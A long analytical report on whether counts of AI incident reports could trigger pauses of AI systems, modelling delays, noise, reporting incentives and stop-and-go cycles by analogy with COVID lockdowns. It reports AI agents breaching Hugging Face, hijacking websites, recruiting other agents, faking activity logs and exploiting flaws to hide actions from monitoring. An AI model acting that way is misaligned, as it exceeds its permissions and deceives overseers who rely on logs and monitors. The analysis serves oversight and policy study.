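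The other cases don't form pairs. Anthropic paused reinforcement learning and later delayed pretraining, which are different stages of training, and only the pause followed an incident. The June order came from a government and affected released models. OpenAI's pauses are the most likely to continue, according to the company's forecast, but so far they look more like responses to new problems in increasingly capable models than the effects of a rule that switches on and off automatically.

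## How late, incomplete and noisy are AI incident reports?

A count of incident reports would be an unreliable trigger for an AI pause today. In the best-documented cases of 2026, the public found out weeks or months later. California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the most serious one, the breach of Hugging Face. Serious incidents may also be so rare that a monthly count would depend heavily on chance.

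### What companies have to report

The EU, California and New York have all passed laws that require AI companies to tell the authorities about certain incidents.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, serious damage to property or the environment | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires actual harm | Same definition as California |
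| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most advanced general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Deadline | For high-risk systems, 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after having reason to believe it happened |

The EU deadlines come from Article 73 of the Act as adopted in 2024. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty, and that those that sign the EU's code of practice report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. SB 53 is already in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the risk-management publisher IRMI. Both state laws shorten the deadline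 to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

All these deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident. A company that takes three months to notice what its agents did, then reports it within two weeks, has met California's deadline. New York's deadline can start running earlier because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough. California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

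The definition of an incident matters even more than the deadline. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that California, New York and Illinois all use the same four categories of incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

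At an August hearing, a state official said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody was hurt, and a pause rule based on SB 53 reports would not have counted the breach. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

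Companies may also fail to report incidents that do qualify. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A low count could mean that few serious incidents occurred, that the definition excluded serious incidents, or that companies did not report them.

Outsiders can't easily see individual incident reports. SB 53, as published on CounselStack, exempts them from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The office could use the original reports to apply a pause rule, but anyone relying on the summary would learn of some incidents about a year late and wouldn't know which model was involved.

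### How long do incidents take to come out?

The table gives rough delays for four sets of events and one restart, all involving OpenAI.

| What happened | When | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents hijacked a German website | May | September | Three to five months |
| Agents behaved irregularly before the Hugging Face breach | May | August | Two to four months |
| Agents breached Hugging Face | June or July | 16 July | At most 45 days |
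| Agents used US government websites in unexpected ways | Summer | 25 September | 25 to 116 days, taking summer as June to August |
| Training restarted | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |

Much of the delay in reporting the government website incidents came from slow discovery. The incidents took place without OpenAI's knowledge, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reported that OpenAI found them during a wider review of its models' behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents.

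A shorter legal deadline would remove only part of such a delay. If a company takes 60 days to discover an incident, California could receive the report 75 days after the incident and New York after 63. Moving from California's deadline to New York's would save 12 days, while halving the time to discovery would save 30.

The Hugging Face breach became public relatively quickly because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face announced it five days before OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. The warning signs took longer to become public. OpenAI said the behaviour behind the breach had appeared more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" in a technical report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

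These delays are probably underestimates, because the table can include only incidents that have already become public. A July incident that stays hidden until next March isn't in the table yet. But a regulator might hear of an incident before the public does. Other companies may be faster or slower than OpenAI, which has been under unusually close scrutiny since July.

Even so, most of the delays are longer than Casella's 11 to 16 days for COVID-19, and some are several times longer.

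Late reports also make the most recent month appear to have had fewer incidents than it did. Suppose the delay averages two months and follows an exponential distribution, so that many reports arrive quickly and a few take very long. By the end of any month, the authority would have heard of only 21 percent of that month's incidents, or about two in ten.

An authority could count each report in the month it arrives instead of waiting for late ones. But a company that searches its old records would then produce a sudden spike in the count. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Those notices came from a review that began after the July breach, so they partly reflect how thoroughly OpenAI searched.

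### What public databases count and miss

Public databases use broader definitions than the state laws. The largest, the AI Incident Database, includes alleged harms and near-harms, according to Gomez and colleagues. It also has a separate category, "issues", for risks that have not yet led to an incident. The Hugging Face breach would count under this approach, though it did not under SB 53.

A threshold has to match the definition of an incident. The OECD, for example, calls an event an "AI incident" only if it led to harm, and an "AI hazard" if it could plausibly have led to harm. (Elsewhere in this report, "hazard" means a rate.) Near misses are usually more common than harms, so a threshold of five events a month might be far too low for a database that includes both.

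Public databases also include only incidents that somebody makes public, so those inside a company may never appear. Even a visible incident can be hard to trace to a particular model. Transluce, an AI research lab, found agents misusing the websites of several federal agencies and state governments, but could not clearly attribute all of this activity to OpenAI. An incident can't trigger a pause on one company's system if it might have involved another company's.

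It isn't obvious what counts as one incident, either. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but most people would call it a single breach. The notices to more than 100 organisations are harder to classify. If five incidents triggered a pause, counting the notices as one incident would not trigger it, but counting each affected organisation separately would give more than twenty times the threshold.

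AI agents can also tamper with the evidence, which a virus can't do. The agents involved in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of their activity logs, according to METR. One of the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research reported in October could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A more capable model might therefore cause more incidents even as the number detected falls.

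### Rules that wait too long

Gomez and colleagues found three features of reporting rules that can cause authorities to miss serious incidents. The same problems would affect a rule for pausing a system, though the study was about when an incident should lead to an international response. The researchers built a flowchart from eight criteria and tried it on ten documented incidents, then changed details of those incidents to see when the flowchart's result changed.

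Waiting for confirmed harm may mean acting too late to prevent more. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer may notice the theft but can't see what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues would escalate some events immediately, including the theft of a dangerous model's weights, expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, and an AI system's escape from its developer's control.

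Judging every incident separately can also hide serious harm. Thousands of manipulative conversations could do a great deal of damage even if each one does little. The proposed remedy is to group small incidents that share a cause and happen within a set period. That could require data from several companies, and sometimes from outside the industry. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors detected the Russian-linked Pravda and Doppelgänger influence campaigns, which produced no signal in any developer's systems.

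The remaining problem is legal language that nobody can apply quickly. The EU definition includes infringements of laws "intended to protect fundamental rights", which a company might need weeks of legal advice to identify. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand. For harms that happen all the time, such as non-consensual deepfakes, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* by Gomez and Machado also calls for agreement on a baseline and on how large an increase should trigger action.

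Ten incidents chosen to cover different kinds of risk can show how these rules fail, but not how often. The Hugging Face breach, which happened after the paper came out in April, is good evidence that waiting for harm is a real problem. A monthly count would detect patterns better than a rule applied to one incident at a time, but only if companies also report smaller incidents.

### Why reports stop during a pause

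The number of reports depends on how much people use a system as well as how dangerous it is:

expected reports per month = hazard × share of full use × reported share.

Suppose a system would cause eight serious incidents a month at full use, and its developer reports half of them. The authority should expect four reports a month. If the authority withdraws the system, the expected number of new incidents falls to zero. Reports of old incidents may come in late, so the monthly count of reports could rise for a while after the pause begins.

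COVID-19 cases also fell when people stopped meeting, but that left fewer infected people to start the next wave. Pausing the use of an AI model doesn't by itself make the model safer.

The authority would learn little at first from a cautious partial restart. If the same system returned at 5 percent of full use, it would produce an average of 0.2 reports a month, with an 82 percent chance of none in the first month. The trial would have to run for 15 months to have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one.

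If twice as many people start using a model, incident reports should roughly double even though each use is as safe as before. Waymo can account for rising use by comparing crashes per mile driven. An AI developer could report incidents per million conversations or per thousand hours of agent activity, but SB 53 doesn't require incident reports to include any measure of use.

The measure would also have to include what companies do internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test at OpenAI, and one of the two models involved was unreleased. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their most capable models first, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Withdrawing a public model would not stop these internal incidents, and some might never be counted.

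### How much of a monthly count is luck?

A rule might pause a system in any month with five or more incident reports. One hypothetical system is fairly safe and averages two incidents a month, all of which its developer reports. Another is dangerous and averages eight, but its developer reports only half. If incidents happen independently, the monthly reports follow Poisson distributions with averages of two and four.

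The rule would pause the safe system in about 5 percent of months and the dangerous one in only 37 percent. Changing the trigger doesn't solve the problem.

| Reports needed for a pause | Safe system, all incidents reported | Dangerous system, half reported | Dangerous system, all reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 76% | 99% |
| 4 | 14% | 57% | 96% |
| 5 | 5% | 37% | 90% |
| 6 | 2% | 21% | 81% |

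With a 5 percent chance of a pause each month, the safe system has a 48 percent chance of at least one pause over a year of operation. The rule would take an average of 2.7 months to pause the dangerous system, which would cause about 22 incidents in that time.

Unequal reporting is a bigger problem here than incomplete reporting. If both developers reported half their incidents, the authority could lower the trigger to three reports a month, which would pause the safe system in 8 percent of months and the dangerous one in 76 percent. But if the dangerous system's developer reported only a quarter of its incidents while the other reported everything, both would average two reports a month and no trigger could separate them.

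Counting over a longer period reduces the noise. A rule that pauses a system after ten reports in a quarter would pause the half-reported dangerous system in 76 percent of quarters and the safe one in 8 percent. The monthly trigger of five would pause them at least once in 75 and 15 percent of quarters, respectively. The quarterly rule therefore pauses the safe system about half as often, but if the authority checks the total only at the end of the quarter, a dangerous system could run for three months before it is paused.

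Real incidents probably won't be independent. One flaw can affect many customers, and one investigation can uncover a batch of old cases. Suppose the safe system's reports always come in pairs, with an average of one pair a month. The average is still two reports a month, but the chance of getting five or more in a month rises from 5 to 8 percent.

### Would companies stop reporting?

A pause rule gives companies a reason to report less. In the example above, the developer of the dangerous system would face a 90 percent chance of a pause each month if it reported every incident. Reporting half of them would lower that chance to 37 percent, and reporting a quarter would lower it to 5 percent.

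Fines may not be enough to prevent this. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later one, but withdrawing a popular model could easily cost more. A company can also legally avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them, because the deadline starts only when it discovers one.

Arnold and Llerena point out that companies already have some reason to stay quiet, because volunteering information attracts more scrutiny. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, California's attorney general announced an investigation. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if companies must report only when they assess a risk, they may do fewer or weaker assessments. They would set minimum standards for the assessments and let companies submit some reports anonymously or as totals.

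Civil aviation has a more established approach. Under international rules, accident investigators try to learn from what happened, separately from any question of blame or liability, so people can admit mistakes without providing evidence against themselves. A similar system for AI might uncover many more near misses.

Anonymous or no-blame reporting would be hard to combine with an automatic pause. The authority can't work out which system to stop from an anonymous report, and a company that is named can still lose its product even if nobody is blamed. The authority could protect reporting by promising to use reports only for learning, but it would then have to base its pauses on outside tests or audits.

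The disclosures of 2026 suggest that companies will report some incidents even when the law doesn't require it. In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, several of OpenAI's competitors disclosed similar behaviour by their own models. But they didn't face an automatic pause triggered by the number of reports, so their disclosures aren't good evidence of what they would do if they did. Outsiders also made some incidents hard to hide. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, and Transluce found traces of OpenAI's agents on the open web. A company could much more easily hide an incident that never left its own systems.

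## Would pauses triggered by AI incidents cycle in the same way?

AI pauses could repeat under a threshold rule, as lockdowns did, but probably for a different reason. Infections fall during a lockdown because infected people recover. Reports about an AI system stop when people stop using it, even if nobody has fixed it, so a rule that only counts reports would restart the system either way. If restarting required tests showing that the hazard had fallen, pauses would recur only if the hazard kept growing back after each repair.

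### Has anyone modeled this?

No published model appears to cover AI pauses that start and end based on incident reports, so the cycle lengths below are calculations with assumed rates. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (March 2026) found few attempts to quantify the effects of AI regulation of any kind, and it lists the effect of public failures on developers' incentives as an open question.

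The closest model is in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026). It describes an AI laboratory that must keep its monthly hazard, the rate at which humans would irreversibly lose control of AI, below a ceiling. When the hazard reaches the ceiling, the lab slows down just enough to stay there and moves the spare computing power into safety research. The lab doesn't cycle between pausing and restarting, because the regulator always knows the current hazard and the lab changes speed gradually.

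*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) presents a model closer to an on-off switch, in which a supervisor takes work back from an AI system that has been making errors. In the model, the supervisor sees each error immediately. According to the paper, detection delays could let incidents build up before the supervisor steps in.

*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulates agents that change their behaviour in response to enforcement, which can be delayed. One population was stable when enforcement was immediate and mostly stable when it came two time steps late, but ran out of control when it came three steps late. Adding a regulator that learned from the same outdated information turned this runaway behaviour into a limit cycle. This suggests that late information could make AI regulation cycle too, although the paper calls the regulator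 experiment exploratory and the agents are much simpler than companies.

A paused system produces no incident reports, which can make it look safer than it is. Some proposals from economics would avoid this problem. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), for example, describes limits on a technology that tighten or loosen as the regulator's beliefs change. A regulator who reasoned carefully would not become more confident in a paused system just because the reports had stopped.

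### What a cycle would require

The epidemic models translate into AI terms fairly directly, except for what happens during the pause.

| Epidemic | AI system |
|---|---|
| Infections grow while people mix | Hazard grows while people use the system |
| Infections fall in a lockdown because people recover | Hazard falls in a pause only if someone repairs the system |
| Recovery brings immunity | Repairs permanently remove some of a limited stock of faults |
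| Births or fading immunity add susceptible people | New releases add faults |
| People travel to places with no lockdown | Customers move to a rival's system |

De Martino and Caccioli's conditions for endless waves have an equivalent for AI systems. The hazard must grow while the system is in use until the reading passes the upper threshold. The reading must then fall below the lower threshold during the pause, and pass the upper threshold again as the hazard grows after the restart.

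The hazard could grow while an AI system is in use because people discover and share new jailbreaks, customers give agents more permissions, and the number of users rises.

A system with a constant hazard above the upper threshold would switch on and off forever if pauses depended on a count of incident reports. If they depended on tests of the paused system, it would stay offline permanently.

### An illustrative cycle

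Suppose a system's hazard doubles every 60 days in use and halves every 20 days under repair. The upper threshold is four times the lower one, and every reading is 15 days old.

If tests measure the hazard during the pause, the system runs for 180 days and stops for 60. The thresholds are two doublings apart. The 15-day delay adds a quarter of a doubling at the top (15/60) and three quarters of a halving at the bottom (15/20), so the hazard doubles three times in each run and halves three times in each pause. The calculation is the same for a lockdown with late case counts.

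If the rule allows a restart as soon as the reports stop, the system runs for 45 days and shuts down for 15. The last reports arrive 15 days after the shutdown, and by then repair has reduced the hazard from 1.19 to 0.71 times the upper threshold. After the restart, the hazard takes 30 days to climb back to that threshold, and the reports that show this arrive 15 days later.

With no repair, the system alternates between 15 days on and 15 days off. The hazard is already above the threshold when the system returns, so the rule stops it as soon as the first reports arrive.

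| How the pause ends | Days running | Days paused | Hazard, as a multiple of the upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests show a low enough hazard | 180 | 60 | 0.15 to 1.19 |
| Reports stop, with repair | 45 | 15 | 0.71 to 1.19 |
| Reports stop, without repair | 15 | 15 | Rises 19 percent per cycle |

The last row isn't a limit cycle, because the hazard never returns to its earlier level. It would grow about eightfold in a year, compared with 68-fold if the system ran all year without pauses. The rule would still seem to be working regularly to someone who watched only the switch.

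The first two rules both keep the system offline a quarter of the time, but the second allows 85 percent more incidents. While the system runs, the hazard averages 0.93 times the upper threshold under the second rule and 0.50 times under the first, where tests end the pause. The second rule also leads to six pauses a year instead of one or two.

If a pause ends when incident reports stop, it lasts as long as the reporting delay. After the restart, the hazard grows for at least that long before new reports can trigger another pause. The hazard therefore rises from one cycle to the next if repair takes longer to halve it than use takes to double it.

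If the rule counted reports over a whole month, the count would take longer to reach zero. But the length of the pause would still depend on the counting period and the delay, not on how much safer the system had become.

### How realistic are these rates?

A doubling time of 60 days is close to one estimate of how fast incident reports have grown. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, studied AI conversations that people had shared on X. According to a summary by the law firm Trowers, the study found nearly 700 cases of scheming-related behaviour, such as deceiving users, between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period, which means it doubled about every 66 days.

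Growth was faster in the summer. The think tank's Loss of Control Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. At that pace, incidents double every 32 days. The incidents include systems lying and ignoring instructions, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), so most are probably much less serious than those a pause rule would count.

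These numbers also cover many systems and depend on what people choose to post. The Hugging Face breach became public in July, and the attention it drew could have made people report more incidents. The hazard of any one system may have grown more slowly than these numbers, or not at all.

The repair rate is harder to check. In Gan's main scenario, the hazard halves every 2.9 months (88 days) if a lab puts all its computing power into safety research. That figure is based on forecasters' judgments and concerns the loss of human control, not everyday incidents. Some repairs are much faster. For example, cutting a training system off from the internet, as OpenAI did during its 11-day pause, can remove one source of danger almost immediately.

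The assumed delay of 15 days is short. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company discovered this only after the Hugging Face breach.

The table changes one assumption at a time. In the last row, incident reports take 90 days to arrive but test results still take 15.

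| | Running and paused, if tests end the pause | Running and paused, if silence ends it | First peak, as a multiple of the upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 180 and 60 days | 45 and 15 days | 1.2 |
| Hazard doubles every 32 days | 103 and 64 days | 24 and 15 days | 1.4 |
| Repair halves hazard every 88 days | 145 and 213 days | 15 and 15 days, hazard rising 6 percent per cycle | 1.2 |
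| Reports take 90 days | 255 and 85 days | 270 and 90 days | 2.8 |

Slow repair makes the biggest difference. The system is then offline 59 percent of the time if pauses end when it passes tests. If they end after a period without incidents, it is offline only half the time, but the hazard keeps growing.

### Lasting repairs would end the cycle

The example assumes that the hazard can always grow back. Traditional models of software reliability instead assume that a program contains a limited number of faults and becomes safer as programmers fix them.

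Soyer (2010), in *Software Reliability*, reviews several of these models. In the best known, which Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972, each failure reveals one fault and programmers remove it. The failure rate is proportional to the number of faults left, so it falls in equal steps to zero. In a later model by Goel and Okumoto, the expected number of failures by time t is

a(1 − e^(−bt)),

where a is the expected number of faults and b is the rate at which failures reveal them. The failure rate falls exponentially.

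Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, derived a limit that requires less knowledge of the program. If a program starts with N faults, its expected failure rate after a time t in use is at most N/(e × t), where e is about 2.718. A fault that causes failures at rate φ has a probability of e^(−φt) of remaining undiscovered, so it adds φe^(−φt) to the expected failure rate. This contribution is largest, at 1/(e × t), when φ is 1/t, because faults that cause failures more often have probably been found already, and those that cause them less often add little.

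After 7.4 months of steady use, the limit for a program with 100 faults drops below five failures a month. From then on, a rule that paused the program at five incidents a month would stop it only in the occasional unlucky month.

Growth in use can cancel this improvement for a while. If use doubles every 60 days, failures under the same limit settle at about 13 a month instead of falling. If each failure leads to a successful repair, the faults would still run out eventually, because 100 faults can cause only 100 failures.

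A finite stock of faults can also produce several pauses before they end, much as immunity does in the SIR model. Suppose a system has 100 faults, most of them hidden. While people use it, they discover how to trigger hidden faults and share what they find, so the number of exposed faults grows until few hidden ones are left. The rule stops the system when 20 faults are exposed, and developers repair exposed faults until only five remain. If N is the total number of faults, and E2 and E1 are the numbers exposed at the upper and lower thresholds, the number of pauses is

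(N − E1) / (E2 − E1), rounded down.

This gives 95/15, or six pauses, which become less frequent. If exposed faults initially double every 60 days, the system runs for 162 days between the first and second pauses and for 960 days between the fifth and sixth. After the sixth pause, too few unrepaired faults remain to reach the threshold again. If readings are 15 days old, there are five pauses, because developers repair more faults during each one.

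AI systems may not have a fixed stock of faults like this. A programmer can often delete the line of code that caused a failure, but a harmful tendency in an AI model is spread across billions of numbers. Retraining the model to remove one tendency might create another.

Reliability researchers have studied similar problems in ordinary software. As Soyer explains, models of "imperfect debugging" allow for repairs that fail or introduce new faults. In the example above, if every two repairs created one new hidden fault, there would be 11 pauses instead of six, and if every repair created one, the pauses would never end.

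A finite stock isn't necessary, though. In a model by Musa and Okumoto, a program can keep failing forever, but each failure and repair makes the next failure less likely, so the rate falls towards zero. The pauses will stop only if repairs reduce the hazard faster than anything else restores it.

### New releases can restore the faults

AI companies regularly replace their models, and each new release can introduce new faults, much as births add susceptible people in an epidemic model. In the example with 100 faults, each pause permanently removes 15. If new releases added 15 hidden faults per cycle, the pauses would continue indefinitely.

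Trowers noted that the fivefold rise in scheming-related incidents coincided with product launches, which is some evidence that releases matter. But launches also bring in new users, which raises the count by itself.

OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning may also fit this explanation, if newer models got around the safeguards it added after the first pause.

New model releases could make pauses recur at irregular intervals. A new model can add many faults at once, whereas births add a few susceptible people to a population every day. If a release immediately pushes the hazard over the upper threshold, the timing of the pause depends on the release date.

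A release could also reduce the hazard, since companies improve their safeguards between models. The cycle would continue only if new faults and capabilities added more risk than those improvements removed.

### Progress continues during a pause

During a deployment pause, a developer can keep making the model's successor more capable. If the developer releases that successor when the pause ends, the hazard may be higher than one would expect from the repairs alone.

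If this progress doubles the hazard every 60 days while repair halves it every 20, the hazard halves only every 30 days during a pause. If tests end the pause, the system runs for 165 days and stops for about 83, so it is offline for a third of the time instead of a quarter. If a lack of new incidents ends the pause, it runs for 30 days and stops for 15. If progress doubled the hazard every 20 days, repair would only offset it, and the system would never pass the tests and restart.

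Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks shows how much progress can continue even when a company postpones training. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the group had used a model to estimate the effect. It estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If it is roughly right, those capabilities would be postponed by only 5 to 7 percent of the 42-day delay.

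This is a forecast, so it can't prove that progress continues at nearly full speed. It also concerns the delay of one pretraining run, and a pause that also stopped experiments could have a much larger effect.

Short waits can matter more if they apply to every model. Lifland reported that continuing Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses new models for capabilities research would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait slows the use of each model to build the next one, whereas a single delayed training run can benefit from research done in the meantime.

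Progress may also speed up after a pause because companies continue to acquire computer chips during it. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a lab would have four times as much after a year's pause. If the lab had used half its computing power before the pause, it could then follow its original development path with an eighth. If it still used half, it would progress faster than before the pause.

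Faster progress of this kind may not be more dangerous. Gan separates the danger of operating a model, which builds up with time, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. In his scenario, a year-long pause at the start reduces the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab later spends less time at the more dangerous levels of capability. Pausing after month 12.8 of the 18-month development period raises the probability, because the model already in use is too dangerous to keep running for another year. Early pauses could also raise it if rapid progress is disproportionately dangerous, but Gan's main calculation assumes it isn't.

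### Users can move to a rival

If people respond to a pause by switching to another company's system, incidents may continue there. Suppose 80 percent of the paused system's use moves to a rival that causes just as many incidents per use. The pause then prevents only 20 percent of the incidents. If the rival's system causes 50 percent more incidents per use, the total rises by 20 percent.

The effect on the cycle depends on whose incidents the rule counts. If it counts incidents across the industry but pauses only one company, the reading would fall to 80 percent of its earlier level and stay there. In the running example, the lower threshold is 25 percent of the upper one, so the pause would never end.

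If the rule counts each company's incidents separately, one pause could trigger another. If a rival started with the same number of users, its use would rise by 80 percent. If its incident count was already above 56 percent of its upper threshold, the new users would push the count over that threshold. The first company might then return just as its rival went offline, and the two could alternate. De Martino and Caccioli left open the similar question of how epidemic waves in weakly connected populations would affect one another.

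There is little evidence on how many users would move to rival models. In August, OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models through Cursor, a popular programming tool, because of a contract dispute, and Anthropic said it would provide more computing capacity for Cursor, according to a headline summary on the Chinese news site that published DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026). This shows that a rival can be ready to step in when a supplier withdraws. But OpenAI gave more than two months' notice, and customers might not be able to switch as easily in an emergency. Usage figures for rival models during the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be better evidence.

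Rivals matter for training pauses as well. Ortutay reported that Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper to Gan's, the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before its follower overtakes it. In the running example with 60-day pauses, six training pauses over about four years would use up that lead if the rival never stopped and neither side gained ground between pauses.

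A joint pause prevents this, but the agreement becomes harder to rely on over time. In the same model, the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years.

### How good is the comparison with epidemics?

The comparison with lockdowns is strongest if incidents cause more incidents. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, one error by an AI system raises the risk of further errors, but this effect fades with time. For example, an agent that wrongly records how a project is set up may take several bad actions based on that record. A pause could then lower the risk without anyone repairing the underlying model, just as a lockdown lowers infections without a cure.

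Harmful behaviour can also spread between agents. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the Hugging Face breach, in which some agents tried to recruit others. In the model, none, some or all of the agents attack, depending on conditions. Stopping all the agents at once could break the chain of recruitment, though according to the records, not every recruited agent took part.

Jailbreaks can spread from person to person in the same way, but a pause is less useful against them because people remember what they have learned. Unless the vulnerability was repaired during the pause, the jailbreak would work again as soon as deployment resumed.

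A more basic problem with the comparison is that a repaired AI system may have nothing left to regrow as infections do. An epidemic can regrow from the few infections left when a lockdown ends, so the thresholds and growth rates determine when the next wave arrives. The next serious AI incident could come from a different fault, a new model or a new use, and its timing may not depend on how the last pause ended.

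Developers can also choose to keep a system offline until they have repaired it. Littlewood and Wright explain in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that it is common in such software to demand the removal of all known faults. Amodei has said that Anthropic could extend its training delay if "we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). That decision depends on the company's judgement of its own progress, and a fall in incident reports would not be enough to end the delay.

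Some dangers can't be reduced by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) treats technological development as irreversible, so going slowly is valuable because society can still decide to stop. A pause triggered by such a danger might never end.

The comparison with lockdowns is weaker for systems that developers test and repair before restarting. Their pauses may well recur, but a company's release schedule would probably predict the next one better than the thresholds would. The comparison works better for a rule that restarts a system as soon as reports stop, although these pauses would be shorter and more frequent than lockdowns, and the hazard could rise throughout.

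## Which pause rules cycle less, and what do they cost?

Changing a pause rule has little effect on the total time a system spends offline, which depends mainly on how fast the hazard grows while the system is running and how fast developers fix it. The rule has more effect on how long each pause lasts and how much harm happens between pauses.

### A wider threshold gap

The table shows what happens to the AI system from the previous section if the authority changes only the lower threshold. A pause ends when tests show a hazard below that threshold, and the readings are 15 days old. The hazard still doubles every 60 days in use and halves every 20 days under repair.

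| Lower threshold, as a share of the upper one | Days running | Days paused | Pauses per year | Average hazard while running, as a multiple of the upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 120 | 40 | 2.3 | 0.64 |
| One quarter | 180 | 60 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| One sixteenth | 300 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

The system is offline a quarter of the time in every row. Lowering the threshold from a quarter to a sixteenth cuts the average hazard by a third and the number of pauses by 40 percent, but each outage lasts 100 days instead of 60. A business that would wait two months for a system to return might not wait more than three. The pause also never ends if the developer can't make the system safe enough to meet the lower threshold.

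A wider gap between the upper and lower thresholds does very little if the pause ends when incident reports stop, because the count falls to zero whatever the lower threshold is. It also doesn't prevent pauses due to chance, since an unlucky month can still push the count to the upper threshold.

The nearest AI counterpart is the harder set of tests that Alaga and Schuett would give a model that has failed.

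### A dial instead of a switch

A graded rule tightens restrictions by degrees as the reading rises, so the hazard can settle at a steady level. Germany came close to this in autumn 2020. *The economics of stop-and-go epidemic control* (Gros and Gros, 2021) reports that infections stayed nearly constant after Germany's partial lockdown, while France, Belgium and Spain imposed stricter lockdowns and had larger swings. Tiers alone do not make a rule graded in this sense. Italy and England had several levels of restriction, but Gros and Gros classed their systems as stop-and-go because regions moved back and forth between levels.

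AI developers already have many of the tools they would need to restrict deployment by degrees. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tiered access, staged deployment and safeguards scaled to the concern detected in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models to select partners first, according to Axios. Amodei has proposed something similar for development. His principles for AI legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors (discussed in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

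A graded response needs fresher data than an on/off pause does. Casella's limit on the delay for a stable graded response was 0.225 times the doubling time. For a hazard that doubles every 60 days, that would be 13.5 days, so the 15-day delay in the example is slightly too long. If the hazard doubled every 32 days, the limit would be about a week.

The other drawback is that the restrictions never fully end. In the example, holding the hazard steady would take a permanent restriction a quarter as strong as a full pause, assuming partial restrictions work in proportion to their strength.

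### Trends and early warnings

An authority can make up for late data by acting on a projected count. For example, it could assume that the count will change by as much next month as it did this month, and pause a system when the projection reaches five reports. It would then catch a growing problem about a month sooner.

The rule based on the projection would also pause safe systems far more often. If a system averages two reports a month and its hazard never changes, this rule would pause it in 20 percent of months, compared with 5 percent for a rule based on the count itself. The projection is twice the latest count minus the previous one, so it doubles any random variation in the latest count and adds the variation in the previous one.

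Counting near misses gives a better early warning because they are more common. If there are ten near misses for every serious incident, the same system averages 20 a month, and typical random variation falls from 71 percent of the average to 22 percent. This works only if near misses rise and fall with serious incidents. A developer that fixes a common but harmless fault would lower the count without making the system much safer.

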